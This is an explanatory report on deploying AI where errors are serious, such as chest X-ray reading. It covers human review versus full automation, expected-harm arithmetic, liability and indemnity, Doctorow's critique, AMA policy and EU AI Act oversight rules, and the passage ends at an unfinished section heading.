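# Using AI where mistakes are serious: human review, liability and safety

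## What makes a failure serious, and how people and AI divide a task

Hospitals, banks and carmakers use artificial intelligence (AI) for work in which a mistake can injure someone or cost them a lot of money. Some writers argue that AI can fully take over only tasks where errors do not matter, and that for other tasks a person must check the output and answer for it. Critics reply that the person who checks often prevents little harm and mostly takes the blame. Others would let the system run unchecked, as long as the company that built or runs it pays for the damage. To follow the dispute, a reader needs to know what part a person can play in an automated decision, what makes an error serious, and what the law means by liability.

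### Who decides: the chest X-ray

Normally a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, looks at a chest X-ray and writes a report that other doctors act on. Chest X-rays are an obvious candidate for automation because they are so common and most of those taken for screening show nothing wrong. They make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*), and between 1% and 20% of those taken for screening show any disease (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*).

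Suppose a hospital buys software that can read radiology images. The AI might draft each report for a radiologist to review, edit and sign. Mosaic Clinical Technologies describes this arrangement for its own experimental models in *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*. It has a human in the loop, which means that a person, called the reviewer, must approve or decide each case before the output takes effect. The hospital might instead send the AI's report straight to the patient's doctor. This is full automation, in which the output takes effect without a person approving that case. Or the hospital might let the reports go out while a radiologist monitors them and can recall one or switch the software off. The radiologist is then a human on the loop, like the safety driver behind the wheel of a self-driving car.

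One product can do several of these things, depending on the film. The Lithuanian firm Oxipit launched ChestLink in 2022. According to its present owner, Sectra, it was the first product for autonomous chest X-ray analysis with European certification in class IIb, a fairly high-risk class of medical device (*Oxipit*). ChestLink signs off the films it finds normal without a radiologist and sends all the others to the radiologists' worklist (Sectra, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*). Sectra recommends this mode to hospitals that already run a semi-autonomous version, so a customer may also move from one degree of automation to another. In the 11 studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, the share of films that AI sorted by itself ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%.

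Nash and colleagues point out that British hospitals cannot use such a product in this way, because UK rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the report. They also warn that radiologists who see only the difficult films may tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has proposed a similar division for breast screening, with radiologists seeing only the scans that the AI flags. Futurism reported his remarks in *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*, along with a response from Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist who, like Katz, has a stake in the outcome. Suhail said that AI-only reads "would immediately result in patient harm and death".

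Even when a person approves each case, her influence on it can be large or close to nil. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish these situations using an idea from the theory of computation. They treat the human as an "oracle" that the program consults, and ask how many of the consultations could change the result. For example, if route-planning software offers a driver one route to accept or reject, she can stop the process but cannot otherwise shape it ("trivial monitoring"). If it offers several routes and she picks one, she performs an "endpoint action". If she and the software go back and forth over the destination, the timing and the stops, they have an "involved interaction". Chiodo and colleagues class trivial monitoring as having a human on the loop, but a driver who has to accept the route before the car sets off is in the loop on the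 definition above, however little she contributes.

EU law requires oversight of high-risk AI, and people oversee whole systems as well as single cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a radiologist who corrects the AI's report on one patient from a developer who watches for drift and retrains the system. Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. Under full automation, the radiologist no longer corrects reports, but the developer can still monitor and retrain the system. For autonomous X-ray reading, Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report on a random sample of the films that the AI has classified as normal.

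### What makes an error consequential

A consequential failure is an error whose harm is severe, or hard to notice or undo before it takes effect. Whether an error counts depends on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, how easily someone will notice it, how many people it affects, and whether many similar errors occur with it.

A failure can have some of these properties without the others. A card payment of £5,000 to the wrong account may leave a family short for a week, but it appears on the statement and the bank can usually return the money. When a scan with a missed tumour is reported as normal, the patient goes home and nothing prompts anyone to look again until symptoms appear. By then it may be too late to correct an error that a second look would have fixed. A car crash is as grave and as final, but everybody at the scene knows at once that something went wrong,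 and investigators can start work the same day. A billing program that overcharges four million households by £2 each does little harm to any one of them.

How easily an error is noticed depends partly on how the work is organized. Hospitals find many misreadings through audits that compare one radiologist's report with another's, and Nash and colleagues note that these audits end once radiologists no longer take part in reporting. Clinical context is also lost if the software that replaces them receives only the X-ray. In their example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even though the X-ray is normal.

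Some governments already grade automated decisions along these lines. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores a project partly on how long the effects of its decisions last and whether officials can reverse them, and the resulting grade determines which safeguards the department must adopt. In a 2024 version, the scale runs from decisions that are "reversible and brief" to those that are "irreversible and perpetual".

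Correlation is the least familiar of the five dimensions. Ten radiologists tend to err on different films, so a second opinion has a fair chance of catching the first one's mistake. If ten hospitals run the same model, a second opinion from another of those hospitals may repeat the mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group of decision-makers who all adopt one algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even when the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. This can happen without a sudden shock or faulty update.

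It is less clear how strong the effect is in practice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of one model used across institutions as perfectly correlated, which is right for an identical model given an identical film, but institutions often adapt what they buy. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether shared components lead to the same people losing out with every decision-maker. Sharing training data reliably made this worse. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that firms adapt to their own tasks, gave mixed results depending on how it was adapted. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews work showing that, for many tasks, several equally accurate models disagree about individual people, so a hospital could in principle buy a second machine reading that does not share all the faults of the first.

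### Counting the harm

A simple formula puts several of these dimensions together:

expected harm = number of cases × error rate × average harm per error

The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) explains. The example below uses invented figures to apply this definition to a fraud filter that sometimes declines a customer's legitimate card payment and to X-ray software that sometimes misses a tumour.

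| | Fraud filter | X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 20,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Errors a year | 200,000 | 10 |
| Average harm per error | £10 | £200,000 |
| Expected harm a year | £2 million | £2 million |

The X-ray software makes errors one-twentieth as often as the bank's filter, but its expected harm is the same. Putting a money value on a missed tumour is crude, but courts and health services do it, and without one the two harms can't be compared. The X-ray software's error rate is harder to estimate beforehand. A bank that tests its filter on 2,000 payments will see about 20 errors and can estimate the rate fairly well. A hospital that tests its software on 2,000 films should expect one missed tumour, but more than a third of the time it will see none and may conclude that the software is safe.

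For systems that act as well as advise, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a longer formula that multiplies the probability of failure, the value at risk, the system's authority to change things without a human, and the number of further steps the error passes through before someone catches it. They call it a conceptual model and have not fitted it to data. It still illustrates how an organisation can reduce harm without improving the AI. For example, a customer-service program that can only draft refunds does less damage when it errs than one that can pay them.

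These sums mean little until we subtract the harm that would have happened anyway, since radiologists also miss things. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a summary from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a Danish study of 1,961 patients in which the hospitals' own reports had passed 158 of 1,231 abnormal films as unremarkable, or nearly 13%. The researchers set an AI tool to miss the same number and had a radiologist grade the severity of all the misses without knowing which were the AI's. The AI's misses were more severe on average. The lead author thought this was probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the AI does not. So two readers with the same error rate can do different amounts of harm. On a more cautious setting, which caught at least 98% of abnormal films, the tool made fewer critical misses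 than the reports had and could still clear between a quarter and a half of the unremarkable films. The study used old films and nobody's treatment depended on the result, and the lead author wanted a trial in live use before any wide adoption.

Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software tuned to catch more than 99% of abnormal films recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones as normal. The remaining normal films would still go to a radiologist, so this caution limits how much work the software saves.

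Sometimes no person is available to do the work in time. According to Nash and colleagues, the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. For a patient in that backlog, the fair comparison is between a software reading today and a radiologist's reading next month. The same software looks much worse in a hospital with enough staff to read every X-ray by the evening.

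Averages can also mislead by hiding serious errors among many easy successes. In one Indian study in the review by Vasilev and colleagues, the AI was wrong on about 0.1% of 1,012,851 films, but it missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones, a third. The reviewers calculated these counts from the study's published accuracy figures and judged the study to have a high risk of bias, so the example is better evidence of how averages mislead than of how well the product works. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* gives a smaller example. When an AI said that a patient had no collapsed lung, it was right 99.7% of the time, but a program that called every film normal would have been right 98.8% of the time, because only 4 of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung. The AI found three of the four.

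The worst outcomes may also be missing from the record. In a hypothetical country with 100 hospitals, each hospital has a 1% chance per year that its software develops a fault and misses 100 tumours before anyone notices. If each hospital runs a different model, about one of them fails in a typical year, and the country learns from it. If they all run the same model and it fails everywhere at once, 10,000 tumours are missed in one year out of 100 on average, and none in the other years. The expected harm is 100 missed tumours a year either way. But the shared model has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure, so a decade without one would not prove that the country was safe from a failure in every hospital at once.

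### Prevention, blame and payment

Suppose the software labels a film normal, the radiologist agrees and signs, and doctors find the tumour a year later. The patient may sue for negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Courts judge this by the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonable professional in the circumstances. A radiologist who misses a shadow that most competent colleagues would also have missed has made an error but has not been negligent. If she was negligent, the hospital that employs her will generally have to pay as well, even if its management was not careless, because employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work.

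The patient may also sue the software's maker. Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the maker is not liable for every error. It is debatable whether software is defective if its maker discloses a miss rate of one abnormal film in a hundred.

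Contracts then shift the cost between parties. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's losses from claims. For example, a software company might promise to reimburse a hospital for any lawsuit over a misreading. An insurer makes a similar promise in return for a premium, and spreads the loss over everyone who buys a policy. These arrangements determine who ultimately pays the patient, but they usually don't change the patient's rights. The European Union directive forbids a maker to limit by contract what it owes the injured person.

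The person who could have prevented a harm, the person who is blamed for it and the party that pays may all be different. In the example, an engineer at the software company might have prevented the harm with almost no effort by choosing a more cautious setting, but the patient blames the radiologist, whose name is on the report, and the hospital's insurer pays. Economists who study accidents would like the cost to fall on the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to do so. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that present rules often fail to do this, because they leave the person who approves the last step liable, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

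Responsibility is even less settled when there is no reviewer. The instructions for commercial radiology software typically make the health professional who uses it responsible for every resulting decision, and Nash and colleagues find it hard to see how that could apply to a film that no professional has looked at. They report that some would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital trust that chose to run the software.

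## The argument that only tasks with harmless errors can be fully automated

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology activist, made this argument in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, a December 2023 essay for the magazine Locus, and developed it in a 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. Large AI models are expensive to run, and investors were paying much of the bill. Doctorow asked whether customers would pay enough to keep the models running once the investors stopped. The answer depends on which jobs AI can take over completely, so his essay about a financial bubble also contains an argument about safety.

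### Stakes and price

In a blog post that accompanied the essay, *What kind of bubble is AI?* (2023), Doctorow sorted uses of AI by how much customers will pay and how well they can tolerate errors. His examples fit into a grid:

| | Errors tolerable | Errors serious |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers pay little** | Portraits of fantasy-game characters at $10 a month; filler text for recipe websites | An app that tells a blind user when the street is safe to cross |
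| **Customers pay a lot** | Almost nothing, in his view | Self-driving cars; software that reads X-rays |

Some products fit in both columns. The app for blind users also names the colour of a shirt, where a mistake harms nobody. The bottom left cell is the one that matters to investors, because a product there could run without human review and still earn a lot. Doctorow wrote that he couldn't think of anything that belonged in that cell.

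Doctorow does not object to all use of AI in radiology. He would prefer that the radiologist spend as long on each X-ray as before, then compare her reading with the AI's and look again if they disagree. This makes radiology more accurate and more expensive. In a December 2025 lecture, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, he guessed that a radiologist who now reads 100 X-rays a day might read 98 this way. He was a cancer patient at the time and said he would be delighted to see AI used like this.

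Doctorow expects AI companies to tell hospitals that they can dismiss nine-tenths of their radiologists, save $20 million a year and give half of the savings to the AI company. A radiologist who reads 100 X-rays in an eight-hour day has just under five minutes for each. If a tenth of the staff had to read the same number of X-rays, they would have 29 seconds for each. Doctorow calls the remaining radiologists "reverse centaurs", people who serve a machine instead of using one, and thinks the hospital would keep them mainly to take the blame when the AI misses a tumour.

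### The steps of the argument

In its strongest form, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. AI makes errors that nobody can predict case by case.
2. Where errors are serious, a person must therefore check every output.
3. A proper check costs about as much as doing the work.
4. So in serious work, AI either raises costs or gets a poor check.
5. So full automation pays only where errors do not matter.

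Step 4 follows from the premises, but step 5 also assumes that whoever buys the AI bears the harm from its errors. A hospital may profit greatly from full automation if it skips the check, keeps the savings and leaves the harm to its patients. Doctorow was aware of this, and wrote that AI companies were betting that their customers would injure people and somehow escape liability. He expected the companies to lose that bet.

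The argument therefore combines a safety claim, that AI should not act unchecked where an error would have serious consequences, with a profit claim, that the remaining uses cannot earn enough to support the industry. Either could be true without the other. If the law let companies escape liability, dangerous automation could be profitable. If a billion people each paid a little for harmless automation, the industry could survive without replacing any radiologists.

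A short post on humancode.us, *A good way to think about automation and AI* (2025), makes only the safety claim. Its rule is that the worse a failure would be, the rarer it has to be. Even a system that kills someone once in a billion uses would kill eight people if everyone alive used it once. The post concludes that AI fails so often that people should use it only where its failures are "merely disappointing". But that conclusion holds only while AI fails more often than the rule allows.

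### What a proper check costs

Suppose a radiologist needs 10 minutes to read a scan. If she reads it independently and then compares her findings with the AI's, she needs 11 minutes. If she only glances at the scan and the AI's report, she needs 2, but she will miss things that she would have caught by reading the scan independently.

In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 scans show a tumour. A radiologist working alone misses one of the ten, and the AI alone misses two. Her time costs £2 a minute, the software costs £1 a scan, and each missed tumour causes £200,000 of harm. If her misses are unrelated to the AI's, both will miss 2% of the tumours, or 0.2 per 1,000 scans. If she only glances at the scans, she catches a quarter of the tumours the AI misses.

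| Per 1,000 scans | Radiologist alone | Independent reading and comparison | Two-minute glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and software | £20,000 | £23,000 | £5,000 |
| Tumours missed | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Harm from misses | £200,000 | £40,000 | £300,000 |
| Total | £220,000 | £63,000 | £305,000 |

The table excludes false alarms and assumes that the radiologist always recognises a tumour when the AI points it out. On these figures, the glance saves the hospital £15,000 but causes £100,000 of additional harm to patients. If the radiologist's catch rate rose from 25% to about 46%, the combined total of hospital costs and patient harm would be the same as when she works alone. The independent reading costs the hospital £3,000 more than using no AI, but prevents £160,000 of harm to patients. AI that raises costs can therefore still be worth the money overall, though perhaps not for whoever pays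 for it.

If each miss did only £200 of harm, the ranking would change, and the best choice would be to send out the AI's reports unread, at a total cost of £1,400.

In general, supervised use is worth its cost when

software + checking + redoing rejected work + harm from errors that slip through < doing the work unaided + harm from human errors

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) builds a mathematical model from similar parts. A worker who hands a task to AI spends effort checking the result, and more effort redoing the task whenever the check finds an error. She also chooses how deeply to check. A shallow check finds the obvious errors with little effort, while a deeper one requires her to redo the calculation independently or consult another expert. She can therefore choose from many checks between the glance and the full reading, and the best one depends on how many more errors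 she catches with each extra minute.

### Predicting which outputs are wrong

In 2023, Doctorow based the first premise on the tendency of AI to "hallucinate", or make things up. The word suits chatbots better than the image classifiers that sort X-rays, but both make mistakes that look like correct answers. Lawyers have since filed many briefs citing cases that an AI invented, and some told the courts they had not known this could happen. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that such inventions are a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch. That may help a court decide that a lawyer was careless, but it doesn't help the lawyer identify which citations are invented.

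Software can help a reviewer by stating how confident it is in each answer. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested this on six kinds of financial paperwork with four AI models. When a tool gave no confidence level, the reviewer had to check everything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the reviewer had to check only 49% of the output, starting with the least confident answers. In 17 of 20 setups, this kept the remaining errors within 1% of all items. Ahuja chose the cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half, so the saving doesn't depend on knowing the results in advance.

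This was a small study by one independent researcher, and most of the documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones. The results also varied by task. When the tools summarised real fund documents, their stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating correct claims from wrong ones.

A model's confidence can also mislead when the facts have changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian law and found they did well on established contract principles, but their "high-confidence error rate" peaked at 31.7% on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. A defender of Doctorow can point out that a lawyer most needs a warning when the law has just changed.

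Using AI to find errors in human work has a similar limit. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system that flags mistakes in American food-aid payments for staff to correct. Even when the simulated AI found every error it was able to detect, it missed other types of error. Ordinary human review could still find some of those in the cases the AI had not flagged.

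So premise 1 is too strong as a claim about whole batches of work. If someone has tested the confidence scores on a task, a reviewer can skip part of the output and know roughly how many errors will remain, though she can't know that any particular output she skips is right.

### Whether every output needs a check

Radiologists also miss things, but hospitals don't have a second radiologist check every report. If patients accept an unchecked human who misses one tumour in ten, it is hard to see why they should reject an unchecked machine that misses one in twenty. Defenders of premise 2 can reply that a radiologist knows the patient's history, and that one radiologist's bad habits don't spread to every hospital in the country. These are good reasons to demand a lower error rate from the machine, but not to reject it whatever its error rate.

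AI may also improve. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a sympathetic review of the 2026 book, objects that the unreliability of present models is not evidence that AI won't improve substantially. But better accuracy doesn't always reduce harm. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical agency that approves applications. AI helps applicants submit three times as many, while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

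*Flow-by-Flow* also argues that accuracy makes checking harder, because human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. It cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that employers must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI improves. Doctorow compares reviewers to airport screeners, who spot water bottles all day but miss the guns that government testers smuggle through. He predicted in August 2023, in a remark quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog, that reviewing every machine decision would turn into "just press the green button".

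This point is a problem for premise 2, because if reviewers can't find the rare errors of an accurate system, requiring them to check every output adds cost but little safety. The choice would then be between using the AI unchecked and not using it.

Companies can also limit harm without checking each case. A shop can let a program pay refunds of up to £50, and trading firms cap their losses instead of approving every order. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect firms to sell guarantees of an AI's results and absorb the loss when it fails. Both methods work best where money can compensate for the damage. A hospital can't cap the harm from a missed tumour, and an insurance payment doesn't cure the patient. Insurers also need a record of past losses to set a price, and a new system has none.

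Premise 2 is therefore most convincing when the harm is severe, irreversible and impossible to cap, and nobody has shown that the AI errs less than the people it would replace. Even then, the check is worth making only if it catches errors.

### Where checking is cheaper than doing

Doctorow concedes that premise 3 is false for some programming. If a programmer asks AI for code that makes a web page look the same in every browser, she can check it by opening the page in a few browsers. Catalini and colleagues think AI products for chat, images and short pieces of code spread first because people could judge the results in seconds.

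A computer can do some of the checking. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating legal rules into a formal language so a program can prove that a conclusion follows from them. The proof applies only to the formalised version of the rules. For vaguer standards, the program can confirm that an argument covers every required factor in the right order, but lawyers may still disagree about the premises.

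Doctorow replies that a quick check may miss the dangerous errors. He gives the example of an AI that calls on a plausible-sounding, ready-made code library that does not exist. Hackers who anticipate the mistake publish a malicious library under that name, and the program downloads it. The page might look fine in every browser while the program steals its users' data.

How much work a check takes also depends on what the AI has claimed. If it marks a suspicious spot on an X-ray, the radiologist can go straight to the spot, but if it reports that the X-ray is normal, she has to search the whole film, which is the job the AI was meant to spare her. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but she has to do the research herself to confirm that the AI hasn't left out an important one. Premise 3 holds fairly well for omissions like these and for matters of judgement.

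Ahuja makes a similar distinction, based on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. AI is worth using to copy fixed facts from a document into a form, even if a person checks every entry, because checking is much quicker than copying. It isn't worth using for judgement-heavy work if checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

Many jobs include some work that is easy to check and some that is not. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists what a lawyer can do when verifying an AI's output takes a lot of effort. She can decline the task, do it without the tool, redo the work as a check, verify what she can and accept the risk on the rest, or split the task and use AI only for the parts she can check. The last option weakens Doctorow's argument most, because it lets AI save time in work where mistakes are serious without careless review. How much time it saves depends on how much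 of the job is easy to check.

### Who gains from a poor check

People may make a proper check even where it takes a lot of work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because court sanctions have made skipping the check worse for them than doing it. There is a little survey evidence that bad experiences make people more careful. Among the 380 Indian law students surveyed in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often, though this is only self-reported.

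Catalini and colleagues, however, expect many companies to skip the check, because the cost of producing work with AI is falling much faster than the cost of checking it, and a company that doesn't check keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. Who controls the pace of work also matters. In June 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, Doctorow said that some radiologists had told him they could dictate how their hospitals used AI because radiologists are in short supply. Step 4 is therefore right that an honest check can be expensive, but hospitals and law firms don't always respond by checking poorly.

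### Cruise and the profit claim

In 2023, Doctorow's main example of failed automation was Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. It had just taken its cars off the road after one dragged a pedestrian 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise also employed about 1.5 people per car to supervise them remotely, so Doctorow concluded that it had replaced one badly paid driver with 1.5 better-paid technicians. He added that cars were "nowhere near driving themselves".

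General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, but Cruise's rival Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Cruise's staffing figure came from one young company with a small fleet, so it was weak evidence about what the technology would cost later.

The 2026 book returns to the profit claim by mocking how banks arrive at valuations in the trillions, according to Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace With AI* (2026). The banks multiply America's 32,000 radiologists by an average salary of $360,000 and assume that employers will pay 80% of that for AI to do the same work. This gives $9.2 billion a year, and they repeat the calculation for every other profession. This is a good criticism for any job in which a person still has to do a full check. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, the hospital saves none of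 her salary, and it will pay for the software only if it values the extra accuracy.

Doctorow also told Democracy Now! that AI companies had spent $1.4 trillion, half of it in the past year, and took in at most $50 billion a year worldwide. At that rate, they would need 28 years of revenue to match what they had already spent, before paying their running costs. These figures are his own estimates, and revenue in one year doesn't determine what customers will pay later. His grid also sorts products by price per customer, but a cheap product can earn a great deal if it has enough customers.

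Doctorow also argues that AI costs more to run as it gains users and improves. *Errors, Not Hallucinations* (Pennisi, 2026) quotes the book's contrast with the early web, which became cheaper to run per user as it grew. Washington Monthly adds his explanation that companies reduce errors by splitting a question into parts and paying to run the model on each one. Ahuja's results partly support this, since tools that reread and corrected their own work took 2.3 times as long as plain ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy. But running costs also depend on chips, electricity and model design, and a high cost matters less if the AI replaces expensive work.

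A narrower version of the profit claim is still true. When serious errors are hard to spot and the only reliable check is to redo the work, an employer can't save much of a professional's time without accepting something close to the AI's error rate. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how often the professional makes mistakes without the AI.

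## The case for an accountable professional who reviews each output

Medical associations and many regulators agree with Doctorow that AI should not act alone where mistakes are serious, but they have more confidence in human review. They think a hospital may use AI even in life-and-death work if a qualified person makes the decision and is accountable for it.

### What the American Medical Association wants

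In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the United States, adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Health insurers increasingly use AI to decide whether to pay for a treatment, and under one of the policies the AMA opposes letting software replace a physician's review in those decisions. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) describes another policy, on clinical care. The AMA will lobby for laws requiring any autonomous or semi-autonomous tool to work "at the direction of the treating physician" and come with auditable evidence that it is safe and effective.

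A physician can direct a tool without approving each thing it does, for example by letting software adjust a patient's insulin dose within limits she has set. An older AMA policy, reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), is stricter. Under it, "with few exceptions", a qualified human should be in the loop for medical decisions and able to override the AI. This person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, so a hospital could not comply by having a technician sign its X-ray reports. The more harm an error could do, the earlier in the patient's care the physician should apply her own judgement.

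Tyroch, a physician, proposed going further, with model laws declaring that AI may not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The delegates adopted a policy that does not ban autonomous tools. They also commissioned a study of how regulators might license AI that performs clinical work.

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, defends its position by saying that patients deserve decisions guided by a physician who understands their individual needs. A report by one of its councils adds that AI's reasoning is often opaque, that generative models make things up, and that nobody has yet established the long-term effect on patients. The Texas Medical Association, whose proposal led to the policy on clinical care, has a different worry. In *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Pierce quotes Philip Bernard, who chairs the association's AI committee,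 as warning of "the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship". Large trials could in time settle the council's doubts about long-term effects, but not Bernard's concern about that relationship.

The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) puts more weight on what physicians offer besides accuracy. It lists five enduring responsibilities: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. Advancing the profession includes making sure new physicians still acquire their own expertise. A radiologist who has only ever edited AI drafts may not notice when a draft is wrong.

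The August statement does not call for physicians to approve every output. The AMA says it is not trying to preserve every task physicians perform today, and it wants them to help decide "where human oversight remains essential". The AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* calls the statement an initial direction and leaves the detailed rules for later.

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* set the statement beside an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel. The piece argued that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at tasks such as diagnosis, and that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. Whyte replied that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. That reply is risky for him because it suggests a hospital could automate the test and leave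 the rest of the patient's care to the physician.

### What regulators ask for

According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization (WHO) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This is roughly right, but the rules vary more than this summary suggests.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) quotes FDA guidance that clinicians should be able to "review the basis for each recommendation" and use their own judgement in the final decision. In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device rules if clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations and are not meant to rely mainly on it. The exemption gives developers a motive to keep a clinician involved, whether or not she improves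 the decision. It does not cover software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray product falls under FDA oversight even if a radiologist signs every report.

The WHO's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, states that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. It also recommends that clinicians and patients help evaluate a system during its development and use. A hospital or regulator can organise much of that evaluation without anyone approving individual outputs.

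Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific. It applies to high-risk systems, which include X-ray software such as ChestLink and programs that rate people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
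- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

A radiologist who monitors outgoing reports and can recall them might have all these powers without approving any report in advance. Article 14 therefore allows a person either to monitor the system and intervene when needed or to approve each output. It requires approval of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

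Article 26 of the Act covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The hospital must follow the developer's instructions and choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. These duties fall on the hospital, so the Act regulates oversight without making the individual overseer liable.

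Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law has postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

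Lawmakers rarely explain what they want the human to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine possible jobs, and one person may have several of them:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for individual circumstances, counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
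| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person and not as a set of data |
| Accountability | Answer for the result, legally or morally |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the system down |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help people use the system and understand its results |

A reviewer can do one of these jobs well and another not at all. Suppose a family doctor receives an AI report that a patient's chest X-ray is normal. She is a good interface with the patient because she explains the result clearly, answers his questions and gives him time to talk about his fears. But if the AI has missed a tumour, she will not correct the error, because she has seen only the report. A radiologist who rereads the X-ray in another building might catch the tumour without meeting the patient.

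The jobs also require different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the output. A reviewer who justifies decisions needs to know how the system reached them, but she doesn't need to be able to change them. Crootof and colleagues suggest that someone who is there only to absorb liability may need no power.

Michigan's unemployment agency provides some evidence that human correction helps. Its software, MIDAS, accused some people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. The 44% error rate also shows that review alone was not enough. The state later settled a lawsuit by agreeing to involve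 a person in every finding of fraud.

Crootof and colleagues warn that people often defend "warm body" jobs by claiming that the humans in them correct errors. They find it predictable that the AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which emphasises that AI assists humans. The AMA's safety argument could still be right despite its interest in physicians' jobs. But regulators could also reduce errors by demanding more accurate software, which a physicians' association has less reason to suggest.

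### A person who answers for the decision

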